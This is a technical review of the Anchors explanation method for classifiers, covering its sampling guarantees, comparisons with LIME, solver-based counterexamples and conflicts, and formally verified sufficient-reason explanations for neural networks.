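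With "superb" fixed, adding "bad" lowers the true precision from 75% to 50%, and adding one of the eight neutral words leaves it at 75%. Adding "not" raises it to 100%, because "bad" can no longer appear without "not". The search chooses "not" and keeps sampling until the lower bound on the new rule's precision exceeds the 95% threshold. If all $n$ copies are positive, this bound is $e^{-3/n}$, which first exceeds 95% at 59 copies, so the search stops there and returns "superb" and "not". With one negative copy in the sample, it would have needed 113 copies.

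Among the 10,000 reviews in the running example, "superb" alone had a precision of 95%. It failed on the copies because a quarter of those that contain it also contain "bad" without "not", as in "photography superb ending bad". The anchor includes "not" to exclude such fragments, which the deletions created.

### What "by construction" guarantees

Ribeiro and colleagues write that anchors are "by construction faithful". This is nearly right for copies drawn from $D$, if "faithful" means that the rule matches the network's outputs. With their settings, the constraint requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of the copies satisfying the rule get the explained label. The constraint applies to the region as a whole, so it does not guarantee the label of any particular input, and it covers real inputs only to the extent that $D$ resembles them. It also does not concern the network's internal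 process, because the search uses only labels.

The guarantee that the method chooses good conditions is even weaker, because it applies to each round separately. A series of nearly optimal choices can still produce a rule that is longer than necessary.

The region can be far from normal use. When a system that answers questions about pictures was given a photograph of a dog, the anchor for its answer "dog" was the single word "What". The altered questions included "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", and the system again answered "dog". The rule accurately describes how the system behaves on such questions, and this behaviour is a real defect, but nobody would ask most of them.

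Software can weaken the guarantee further. Seldon's Alibi library has its own version of the search, documented in *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module*. It allows a default margin of 0.05 around the required precision, so a rule can pass a threshold of 95% when its lower bound is only just above 90%. Alibi also divides numbers such as age into ranges. Inputs in all the same ranges can still get different labels, so sometimes no rule built from those ranges is precise enough. In that case, according to Alibi's documentation, the software returns the best rule it found, even though that rule falls short of the required precision.

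A rule that meets the constraint may still explain little. One way to check this without looking inside the network is to count the rule's conditions. In an example from the 2018 paper, a classifier gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor had nine conditions, each on a different one of the 12 recorded features. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such an anchor reveals little beyond the fact that the input lies near a decision boundary.

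### Anchors against LIME in 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME on three tabular datasets, used to predict income (Adult), whether a released prisoner would be rearrested (Recidivism), and whether a loan would go bad (Lending). For each task, they explained three classifiers: logistic regression, 400 boosted trees, and a neural network with two layers of 50 units.

The Anchors paper reports a simulation of people who used anchors or LIME explanations to predict the classifier's labels on test data. An anchor user made a prediction only when the rule applied. Since LIME does not specify where its scores apply, the simulation included two kinds of LIME user. The naive user applied each explanation to every test input. The tuned user made a prediction only when LIME's linear model was sufficiently confident, with the cutoff chosen to match the anchors' precision.

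| Dataset | Classifier | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | Tuned LIME coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Adult | Boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult | Neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism | Boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
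| Recidivism | Neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Lending | Logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Lending | Boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending | Neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors were far more precise than naive LIME in every case, but the naive user applies a local explanation everywhere, which LIME was not designed for. The comparison with the tuned user favors LIME, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose the cutoffs by looking at the test data, which no real user could do. Those cutoffs ranged from 67% to 91%. At equal precision, tuned LIME had larger coverage in five of the nine cases and anchors in four. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a clear boundary is useful than that anchors generally have larger coverage.

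The neural network had the lowest anchor coverage on all three datasets. On Recidivism, its average anchor applied to about one person in ninety. Two of the average precisions on Recidivism are below the 95% threshold. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the search tested recombined rows and the simulated users saw real ones.

A set of anchors can cover many more inputs than a single anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues described a greedy procedure that picks anchors to cover as many validation inputs as possible. For the boosted trees on Recidivism, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the test data. In the 2016 paper, two rules covered 65% of Adult and 81% of a dataset of hospital readmissions.

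### Which words end up in an anchor

Lopardo and colleagues studied which words the method selects, whereas the experiments with LIME measured whether anchors predict labels. They used classifiers simple enough for the right answer to be known. They analysed an idealized search that checks every possible anchor and, among the shortest that are precise enough, chooses the most precise. In their tests, its results were similar to the released software's, though less so on long reviews.

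They first proved that the software's sampling procedure is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each word outside the anchor and removing the word if the coin lands heads. A random copy therefore keeps all the words of an anchor of length $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, so maximizing coverage under this distribution is the same as minimizing length. Lopardo and Garreau (2022) also note this in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*. Coverage in this sense doesn't measure how many real reviews a rule applies to. The anchors "superb" and "is" both have a coverage of one half, even though far more real reviews contain "is".

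If the classifier ignores a word, the idealized search never includes it in an anchor, because removing it would shorten the anchor without changing its precision. The released software sometimes includes such words. Lopardo and colleagues ran it 100 times on a classifier that gave the word "indie" no weight, and "indie" appeared in four of the anchors it returned. They suspect that the approximate search is the cause. A word's presence in an anchor therefore does not prove that the classifier uses it.

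A word's absence from an anchor also doesn't prove that the classifier ignores it. Consider a classifier that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly contains both words. If "very" occurs $m$ times, at least one occurrence remains after the random deletions with probability $1 - 2^{-m}$, which is 93.75% for four occurrences and 96.9% for five. With five, "good" alone passes the 95% threshold, so the anchor omits "very" even though the classifier still requires it. The released software omitted "very" in most of 100 runs. LIME avoids the problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

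Lopardo and Garreau found another way that Anchors can omit a relevant word. They built one classifier that accepts reviews containing "good" and another that accepts reviews containing either "good" or both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, Anchors returned "good" for both classifiers, because one word is shorter than two. The rule was true of both classifiers but didn't show how they differed. LIME, by contrast, gave weight to all three words for the second classifier.

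For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues worked out the order in which words enter an anchor. Their classifiers use TF-IDF, a standard way of turning text into numbers that gives rare words more weight. If word $j$ occurs $m_j$ times in the review, its input value is $m_j v_j$, where

$$v_j = \ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

is the inverse document frequency of a word found in $N_j$ of $N$ documents. If the classifier multiplies this input by a coefficient $\lambda_j$, deleting one occurrence of the word lowers the score by $\lambda_j v_j$. Using an approximation to the precision, and under a condition on the classifier's intercept, they proved that the search adds words in order of $\lambda_j v_j$, starting with the largest, and uses only words that favour the explained label. The number of occurrences does not affect the order, because each deletion removes only one of them.

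A neural network is not linear, but small changes to its input have an approximately linear effect on its output. Lopardo and colleagues therefore replaced $\lambda_j$ with the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with input $j$. They tested this on networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, trained on three sets of reviews. They compared each anchor with the same number of words, chosen for having the highest reweighted gradients. They measured overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 on all positively classified reviews, and between 0.52 and 0.88 on those where the network was less confident.

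Overlap is lower on confident predictions because many short anchors pass the threshold when a network gives a label very high probability, and the software picks among them more or less at random. These results come from networks that receive word counts, not sequences of words, so they do not establish how Anchors selects words for a transformer.

### The cost of a search

A search may need thousands of runs of the classifier, which take little time for a small network but a long time for a language model. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 0.23 seconds per explanation for a small network on the Adult data. An explanation took 513 seconds when the classifier was Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the inputs were short film reviews.

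The MAnchors method saves computation by reusing earlier searches. It stores each search's unfinished rule, which has a precision of about 80%. For a new review, it finds the most similar stored review and replaces each word in that review's unfinished rule with the closest word in the new one. For example, "best" might become "nice". The normal search then starts from this rule instead of the empty one.

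For Llama, this cut the average time to 59 seconds, which was 8.74 times faster, and used 87% fewer samples. The speed-up was between 1.69 and 2.11 times for five smaller models on tables, text and images. For Gemma, another language model, it was 4.56 times on film reviews and 2.91 times on news articles.

MAnchors and the original search both aim for 95% precision, but Yu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.6 for both. By their own definition, this requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the threshold. MAnchors found rules for Llama faster, but they were longer, averaging 5.39 conditions instead of 4.34, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored reviews that are not similar enough to the new one. The borrowed conditions then fit poorly, and the search has to add others to reach the threshold. An anchor can therefore contain a word only because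 it came from a different review.

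## Do anchors hold on inputs they were not tested on?

The Anchors search tests a rule on altered copies of a single input, but people apply the rule to new inputs, which follow a different distribution. The rule's precision on those inputs can be higher or lower than the search's estimate.

### One rule under three distributions

Suppose a network predicts income from a person's occupation and weekly working hours, which are grouped into four ranges. It labels every farmer as earning at most $50,000, except those who work over 60 hours. Consider the rule "if the person is a farmer, the income is at most $50,000". The data describe 10,000 people, 400 of whom work over 60 hours. They include 500 farmers, 100 of whom work over 60 hours.

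Anchors makes each copy by keeping "farmer" and taking the hours of a random person. The rule fails when those hours exceed 60. Only 4% of people work that much, so the rule's precision on the copies is 96%, which passes the 95% threshold. But 20% of real farmers work over 60 hours, so its precision among them is 80%. If we count each possible combination once, precision is 75%, because the rule fails in one of the four ranges of hours.

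Suppose the network treats retired people the same way, and only two of the 1,000 retired people in the data work over 60 hours. The same rule for "retired" then holds more often for real people than for copies.

| Inputs | Precision for "farmer" | Precision for "retired" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | 96% | 96% |
| Real people | 80% | 99.8% |
| Every combination, counted once | 75% | 75% |

Taking the hours from a random person breaks the link between occupation and hours. Making more copies would not help, because it would only make the 96% estimate more accurate.

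### Counting exceptions in a neural network

*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) measured the precision of anchors over all combinations of feature values. It used binarized neural networks, whose weights and signals between layers are all +1 or −1. The networks had about 25 neurons per layer and performed the three tasks from the 2018 Anchors experiments, on the Adult, Recidivism and Lending data.

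A neuron in such a network adds up +1s and −1s and compares the total with a threshold. This amounts to checking whether at least $k$ of its inputs match their weights, a condition that Boolean logic can express. Joining the conditions for all the neurons gives one large formula $G$, whose solutions are the possible inputs paired with the network's labels. For Adult, the formula had 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. Narodytska and colleagues then added the anchor's conditions $\pi$ and a description $V$ of the valid inputs. Writing $\#$ for the number of solutions and $s$ for the network's label, the precision of the anchor for an input $x$ is

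$$\frac{\#(G \wedge \pi \wedge V \wedge s = f(x))}{\#(G \wedge \pi \wedge V)}.$$

Exact counting was too slow even for these small networks, so they estimated the counts with a program called ApproxMC3. With their settings, it guarantees only an 80% chance that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. They relied on earlier studies and their own preliminary tests, in which the typical error was about 4%.

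They computed 300 anchors for each dataset. The average precision that Anchors reported was over 99%, but the counts gave much lower figures.

| Dataset | Average gap, all combinations | Average gap, nearby combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 13 points | 8 points |
| Recidivism | 25 points | 21 points |
| Adult | 34 points | 20 points |

Average precision over all combinations was therefore about 86% on Lending, 74% on Recidivism and 65% on Adult. Narodytska and colleagues report these average gaps but not how many anchors fell below 95%. They also mention that ordinary random sampling could have measured this precision efficiently. The gap therefore comes from the choice of distribution, and sampling combinations evenly would reveal it without logic-based methods.

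The "nearby" combinations satisfy the anchor and differ from the explained input in at most half of the remaining features. Many of them are not very close to the input, because there are more ways to change several features than to change one. With ten remaining features of five values each, 81% of the nearby combinations differ from the input in exactly five. This may be why the gap shrank so little on Recidivism.

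### Searching for a single exception

Another way to check an anchor is to search for exceptions to it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, with 50 trees per class. They translated the trees into a formula and used a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for an input that satisfies the anchor but gets a different label. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the anchor holds for every input that meets its conditions.

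One example is a small model that sorts animals into classes. For a pit viper, the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, therefore reptile". A toad meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. The toad is in the dataset, so this exception is not an artificial combination of features.

The table shows how many anchors had at least one counterexample. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and German credit contains records of borrowers.

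| Dataset | Inputs explained | Anchors with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% |
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% |

An anchor fails this test if it has one exception among millions of combinations, even if its precision is 99.9%, so these percentages do not measure how often the anchors are wrong. The low figure for Lending probably reflects the importance of one feature, the credit score. Ribeiro and colleagues found that very high or very low credit scores were sufficient for their boosted trees' predictions, and the average Lending anchor in the solver study had only 1.3 conditions.

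When treated as rules about the features they name, LIME's explanations failed less often than anchors on four of the five datasets. But Ignatiev and colleagues had set the number of features LIME used, based on explanations they had already proved correct. LIME's explanations were therefore usually longer than the anchors, which made them less likely to fail.

The Anchors paper defines an anchor as a rule for which changes to the other features "do not matter", but it also says the prediction is "(almost) always the same" when the rule applies, and its formal definition requires only high precision. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) relies on the "do not matter" wording to argue that a single exception is enough to reject an anchor. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) goes further and describes the results of Anchors, LIME and SHAP as unsound. The solver results refute the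 claim that the other features never matter, but not the claim of 95% precision, which allows exceptions and concerns a different set of inputs.

### Exceptions that never occur

The strongest defence of anchors is that many of these exceptions could never occur. Counting every combination of values includes husbands whose marital status is "never married" and infants with doctorates, and a rule that fails only for such people will not fail in use.

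Some of the researchers who developed the logical checks have also made this point. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted background rules from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They added these rules to the formula so that the solver could no longer return an unmarried husband as a counterexample. They report that this can significantly improve the estimated correctness of anchors.

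The background rules hold for every training record, but a new record may break one, so adding the rules can exclude rare inputs as well as impossible ones. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues partly address this by identifying which rules an explanation depends on, so that a person can judge whether those rules are reasonable.

The 2018 experiments also support the defence. Anchors for neural networks had an average precision between 93% and 97% on real test records from all three datasets. Narodytska and colleagues studied binarized networks instead, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But the difference is large, especially on Adult, and it suggests that most exceptions involve rare combinations of feature values.

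This defence works for the retired people in the example above, but not for the farmers. The exceptions among the farmers are real people, and the copies made them look rarer than they are. Someone who plans to rely on an anchor should therefore check it on real inputs that satisfy its conditions.

### Two anchors for the same input

Anchors for different inputs can overlap, and sometimes they predict different labels for the same input. Consider two rules about people who work between 1 and 50 hours a week:

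- If the person is aged 21 to 40, the income is at most $50,000.
- If the person is aged 39 to 58, the income is over $50,000.

Each rule covers a box of 20 ages by 50 hours, or 1,000 combinations. The boxes share the 100 combinations for ages 39 and 40. The network gives each shared combination only one label, so at least one of the rules is wrong about it. Two exact rules with different labels therefore cannot overlap.

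Two rules with 95% precision can contradict each other on the same input. Suppose the network predicts the lower income up to age 39 and the higher income from age 40. One rule predicts the lower income and the other predicts the higher income. Each covers 1,000 equally likely combinations of feature values, and both cover the same 50 combinations for age 39 and the same 50 for age 40. The first rule is wrong about the 50 for age 40, and the second is wrong about the 50 for age 39, so both have a precision of 95%.

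The overlap could not be any larger. Every combination in it is an exception to at least one rule, so for regions $A$ and $B$ with precisions $p_A$ and $p_B$,

$$|A \cap B| \le (1-p_A)|A| + (1-p_B)|B|.$$

With 1,000 combinations in each region and 95% precision, the right-hand side is 100. If the regions differ in size, the smaller can lie entirely inside the larger. For example, a region of 50 combinations could consist of all the exceptions to a rule that covers 1,000.

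Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for such conflicts. They repeated the 2018 setup with four kinds of classifier and computed anchors for the validation records. For each pair of anchors with different labels, they asked a solver whether the formula

$$\mathcal{B} \wedge L_i \wedge L_j$$

is satisfiable, meaning that some input makes it true. Here $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the conditions of the two anchors, and $\mathcal{B}$ contains basic facts about the features, such as that a length of 17 is not greater than 30. The table shows the percentage of these pairs that can apply to the same input.

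| Dataset | Neural network | Boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 0.52% | 0.31% | 0.25% | 7.81% |
| Lending | 1.07% | 2.47% | 1.18% | 9.38% |
| Adult | 3.61% | 4.03% | 3.27% | 7.86% |

Even a small percentage of conflicting pairs can mean many conflicts. The neural network on Adult had 597 anchors and 3,212 conflicting pairs, so each anchor conflicted with almost 11 others on average. On Lending, the network's 159 anchors had 66 conflicting pairs, an average of less than one conflict per anchor. Some conflicts may occur only on inputs describing people who could not exist, because $\mathcal{B}$ rules out contradictions within a feature but not strange combinations of features.

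Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers have fewer conflicting anchors. Their results for Lending do not fit this well, since the neural network had both the lowest test accuracy of the four classifiers and the lowest percentage of conflicts. The size of the regions may matter more, because larger regions are more likely to overlap. In the 2018 experiments, anchors for logistic regression had the largest coverage on all three datasets.

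Conflicts are unavoidable for text if both labels have anchors. A text anchor only requires certain words to be present, so one review can contain the words of both anchors. If "superb" is an anchor for positive and "dreadful" is an anchor for negative, a review with both words must break one of the rules.

### Better ranges and more realistic copies

Some researchers have tried to improve anchors by changing how the method divides numbers into ranges. Suppose a network's prediction changes at age 40, but the available ranges are 29 to 37 and 38 to 48. A rule that uses the second range will cover people on both sides of the change. In *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) tested MDLP, a method that places the boundaries where the classifier's labels change and uses as few ranges as possible.

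Delaunay scored the anchors by the harmonic mean of their precision and coverage, after dividing coverage by the share of inputs with the explained label. On Titanic passenger data, MDLP scored 0.93, while the three methods already available in Anchors scored at most 0.42. MDLP's anchors were also shorter, averaging 2.6 conditions compared with at least 3.5 for the other three methods. On Adult, however, dividing each feature into quarters scored 0.98 for all four classifiers, while MDLP scored between 0.65 and 0.96. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) mentions a method by Amoukou and Brunel that avoids fixed ranges and finds similar rules directly from continuous values.

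For text, the obvious improvement is to make copies that look more like real sentences. The default copies can be hard to read, such as one of a film review in a Seldon demonstration that begins "a UNK flashy but narratively UNK UNK emotionally vapid exercise". The company's software can also replace words with similar ones or use a language model to fill the gaps, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*.

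More natural copies did not consistently lead to better scores. Delaunay compared two ways of making copies, masking words and replacing them with others of the same part of speech, on ten texts from each of two datasets, using classifiers that count words. A third method made copies by adding words to the text and allowed conditions about absent words, so a rule could require "superb" but exclude "wasted". The table shows the scores for the neural network.

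| Dataset | Masked words | Replaced words | Absent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Tweets | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

For the other three classifiers, replacing words also scored lower than masking on film reviews, but higher on tweets. Delaunay says the scores on film reviews are low because a single new word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore its label, which leads to longer and narrower anchors. But Delaunay defines precision and coverage on the generated copies, for both tables and text. The perfect score for masking therefore shows that the anchors fit masked reviews, but not how well they fit real ones.

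Ignatiev and colleagues repaired a faulty anchor by starting with all the features of the input being explained and trying to drop them one at a time, beginning with those outside the anchor. They dropped a feature only if the solver could prove that the remaining ones still guaranteed the label. The pit viper's rule became "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail", which excludes the toad. The repairs lengthened the average rule from 1.3 to 1.4 conditions on Lending, from 3.3 to 6.0 on Recidivism, and from 2.2 to 9.0 on German credit.

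## Can a rule be proved for every input in its region?

Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver to repair anchors so that they hold for every input in their region, including untested ones. Proving this is much harder for neural networks than for boosted trees, so researchers usually shrink the region to make the proof feasible.

### Sufficient reasons

Let $S$ be a subset of an input's features. Write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for the input that takes its values from $x$ on the features in $S$ and from another input $z$ on all the others. The set $S$ is a sufficient reason for the label of $x$ if

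$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{X}.$$

The corresponding rule is "if the features in $S$ have these values, the label is $f(x)$". Its precision is 100% under any distribution of inputs, which sampling cannot guarantee for an anchor.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced such explanations for Bayesian network classifiers, which compute a label from a diagram of linked probabilities. They used the concept of a prime implicant from logic, a set of conditions that guarantees a result but would no longer do so if any one condition were removed. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva extended the idea to other models, including neural networks. They called these sets abductive explanations, after abduction, which is reasoning from an outcome back to something that would account for it.

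The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for small ones. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if removing any feature breaks the guarantee. A smallest sufficient reason, meaning one with the fewest features possible for that input, is always subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal one can have many more features.

A network with three inputs between 0 and 1 shows the difference. Its score is

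$$s(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x_3 - 0.5),$$

where $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$ is a standard operation in neural networks. The label is positive if the score is above 0.2. This happens when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both fairly large, and a large $x_3$ counts slightly against it.

The input (0.3, 0.1, 1) has a score of −0.25, so its label is negative. Fixing $x_2$ at 0.1 guarantees this label, because the score then cannot exceed 0.1. Fixing $x_1$ at 0.3 and $x_3$ at 1 also guarantees it, because the score is then at most 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_3$ is enough alone, since the score can reach 0.3 with only $x_1$ fixed and 0.75 with only $x_3$ fixed. The set $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is therefore subset-minimal, although it is twice as large as $\{x_2\}$.

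### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a subset-minimal set is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed and tests them one by one. In each test, it lets the feature vary along with those already freed and runs a verifier, a program that looks for a counterexample or a proof that none exists. The algorithm frees the feature if there is a proof and keeps it fixed if there is a counterexample.

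The table shows the steps for the input (1, 1, 0), which has a score of 1 and a positive label.

| Feature tested | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0, at (0, 1, 0) | Counterexample, so $x_1$ stays fixed |
| $x_2$ | 0, at (1, 0, 0) | Counterexample, so $x_2$ stays fixed |
| $x_3$ | 0.75, at (1, 1, 1) | Always positive, so $x_3$ is free |

The result is the rule "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the label is positive". It holds for every value of $x_3$ because, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed at 1, the first ReLU outputs 1 and the second outputs between 0 and 0.5, so the score lies between 0.75 and 1.

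The algorithm needs only one pass through the features. If changing $x_1$ can alter the label at one step, it can still do so after later steps free more features, so the algorithm never has to retest a feature it has fixed. An input with $n$ features therefore needs $n$ runs of the verifier.

The order of the tests affects the result. For the input (0.3, 0.1, 1), the algorithm returns $\{x_2\}$ if it tests $x_1$ first, but $\{x_1, x_3\}$ if it tests $x_2$ first. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Explanations averaged 153 pixels when testing began with the pixels that had the least influence on the output, and 231 when it followed the pixels' order in the image.

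In a realistic network, each input feeds many neurons, and simple bounds on each neuron's output are often too wide to settle the question. The verifier then picks a ReLU and considers two cases, one where it outputs zero and one where it passes its input on unchanged. Each case is easier to analyse, but $k$ undecided ReLUs can lead to $2^k$ cases. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit and sometimes stop without an answer. When that happens, the algorithm has to keep the feature, so the rule is still true but may include unnecessary features.

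### Rules that hold only near the input

Most methods for neural networks prove something weaker. They let each free feature move by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$ from its original value, so the region of the rule becomes

$$\{x' \in \mathcal{X} : x'_S = x_S \text{ and } |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

One reason is that proofs take less computation when the inputs can barely move, because the bounds on the neurons are tighter. Another is that guarantees over the whole input space can require very large sets of features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) describe this as a common criticism of the original definition in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

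The restriction can leave the explanation empty. Suppose the input is again (1, 1, 0) and each feature can move by at most 0.1. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are at least 0.9, $x_3$ is at most 0.1, and the score is at least 0.8. The label stays positive everywhere within these limits, so the algorithm frees all three features and returns the empty set. Researchers call this stability local robustness. It may be useful to know about, but it doesn't single out any feature. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) say in *FAME* that no valid explanation exists in this case, and they leave such inputs out of their averages.

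The explanation of this one prediction changes several times as the limit grows.

| Largest change allowed | Subset-minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | the empty set |
| 0.5 | $\{x_1\}$ or $\{x_2\}$ |
| 0.75 | $\{x_1, x_2\}$, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ or $\{x_2, x_3\}$ |
| 1 (the whole input space) | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ |

The same thing happens with images. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduced the limit from 0.012 to 0.007, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average MNIST explanation shrank from 219 pixels to 59. Researchers usually prefer smaller explanations, but these were smaller because the guarantee was weaker.

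The restriction also shrinks the rule's region until it contains hardly any inputs the network will receive, although the rule is still proved for every input in it. With a limit of 0.01, a free pixel can change by at most 1% of its range. Another person's handwritten 7 will almost certainly differ by more than that in at least one pixel, so a rule proved for one 7 won't cover the next.

### Why the smallest set is harder to find

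Even a single verification query is hard. If the label can change within the region, one counterexample proves it, and running the network once is enough to check that counterexample. Problems whose solutions are this easy to check form the class NP, and verifying ReLU networks is among the hardest of them. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason requires deciding whether some set of at most $k$ features guarantees the label for every value of the others. Even checking one set takes a verification query, and there are too many sets to try, with more than $10^{22}$ ways to choose ten pixels from an MNIST image. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that the problem is hard for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is larger. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions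 Break Explainability?* that, as a result, finding the smallest set can take exponentially many verification queries under standard assumptions, compared with $n$ for a subset-minimal one.

Both tasks are easier for decision trees. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that a subset-minimal set for a tree can be found in polynomial time, though finding the smallest set is still NP-hard. These are all worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to explain.

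### Proofs for larger networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the deletion algorithm by running most of the queries on a smaller network. The method merges neurons that behave similarly and adds error bounds, so the small network outputs a range of scores that always contains the original network's score. Any set of features that guarantees the label for the small network therefore also guarantees it for the original. If the proof fails on the small network, the method looks for a counterexample that also works on the original. If there is none, it restores some of the merged neurons and tries again. The small network starts with 10% of the neurons and gains another 10% each time.

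This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, for a network with seven layers of 200 neurons. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the average fell from 6.5 to 2.8 hours. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the average explanation had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the ordinary deletion algorithm. Anchors took about half a second, but only a quarter of its MNIST explanations guaranteed the label within the same small region.

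Testing several features at once would save more time, but separate proofs don't add up. In the three-input network, with a limit of 0.5, it is safe to free $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone. Freeing both allows the input (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has a score of zero. FAME therefore calculates the joint effect of a whole batch. For every competing label $i$, it finds a bound $b_i$ on how far that label's score exceeds the predicted label's when nothing varies, and a cost $c_{ij}$, the most that freeing pixel $j$ could add. It can free a set $A$ of pixels if

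$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every competing label } i.$$

Each $-b_i$ is a limit, and the method is meant to free as many pixels as these limits allow. FAME first picks the pixels that use up the least of the limits, then recalculates the bounds for the smaller problem that remains, and repeats.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an earlier program that frees pixels in batches by binary search. They ran VeriX+ alone and as a final step after FAME. The table shows the average number of pixels in the explanation and the average time.

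| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller, but they are larger in the third row. The networks are also tiny, with just 20 ReLUs in the fully connected ones.

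On ResNet-2B, a deeper network that classifies small photographs of 1,024 pixels, exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and freed an average of 476 pixels, leaving 548 in the explanation. For the full procedure, which adds a final round of tests, the reported average is 241. Since extra tests can only free more pixels, the two averages probably cover different sets of images. Either way, the average explanation contains more than half of the picture, and nobody has shown that it needs all those pixels.

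De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explained a much larger network, a convolutional one with 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. They report that earlier studies obtained provably subset-minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their algorithm, FaVeX, saves work by reusing results from earlier queries. The queries for one explanation differ only in which features are fixed, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also points out, so the case splits that settled one query often help with the next.

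On the large network, the ordinary definition gave poor results. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, an explanation of an MNIST digit took four hours and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no counterexample to show that any of these pixels mattered. Each was included only because its query timed out.

De Palma and colleagues therefore proposed a definition that separates the two cases. When a query times out, the pixel is marked as unknown, and later searches may vary the unknown pixels too, which makes counterexamples easier to find. With this definition, the average digit explanation took 74 minutes and had 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and about 249 were unknown, though these averages come from only three images. A pixel's counterexample may also depend on changes to the unknown pixels, so it doesn't prove that the rule would fail without that pixel.

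### Networks that are easier to explain

Another approach is to restrict the network. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs:

$$s(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

No feature can affect what another one contributes, so the damage from freeing several features is just the sum of the damage from each.

Suppose such a model gives a positive label whenever the score is at least 0, and an input has a score of 1. Changing its five features could lower the score by at most 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Freeing the first three could lower it by at most 0.65, but freeing the fourth as well could lower it by 1.15, making the score negative. The last two features therefore form a smallest sufficient reason. A deletion algorithm that freed the fifth feature first could free nothing else and would return the other four.

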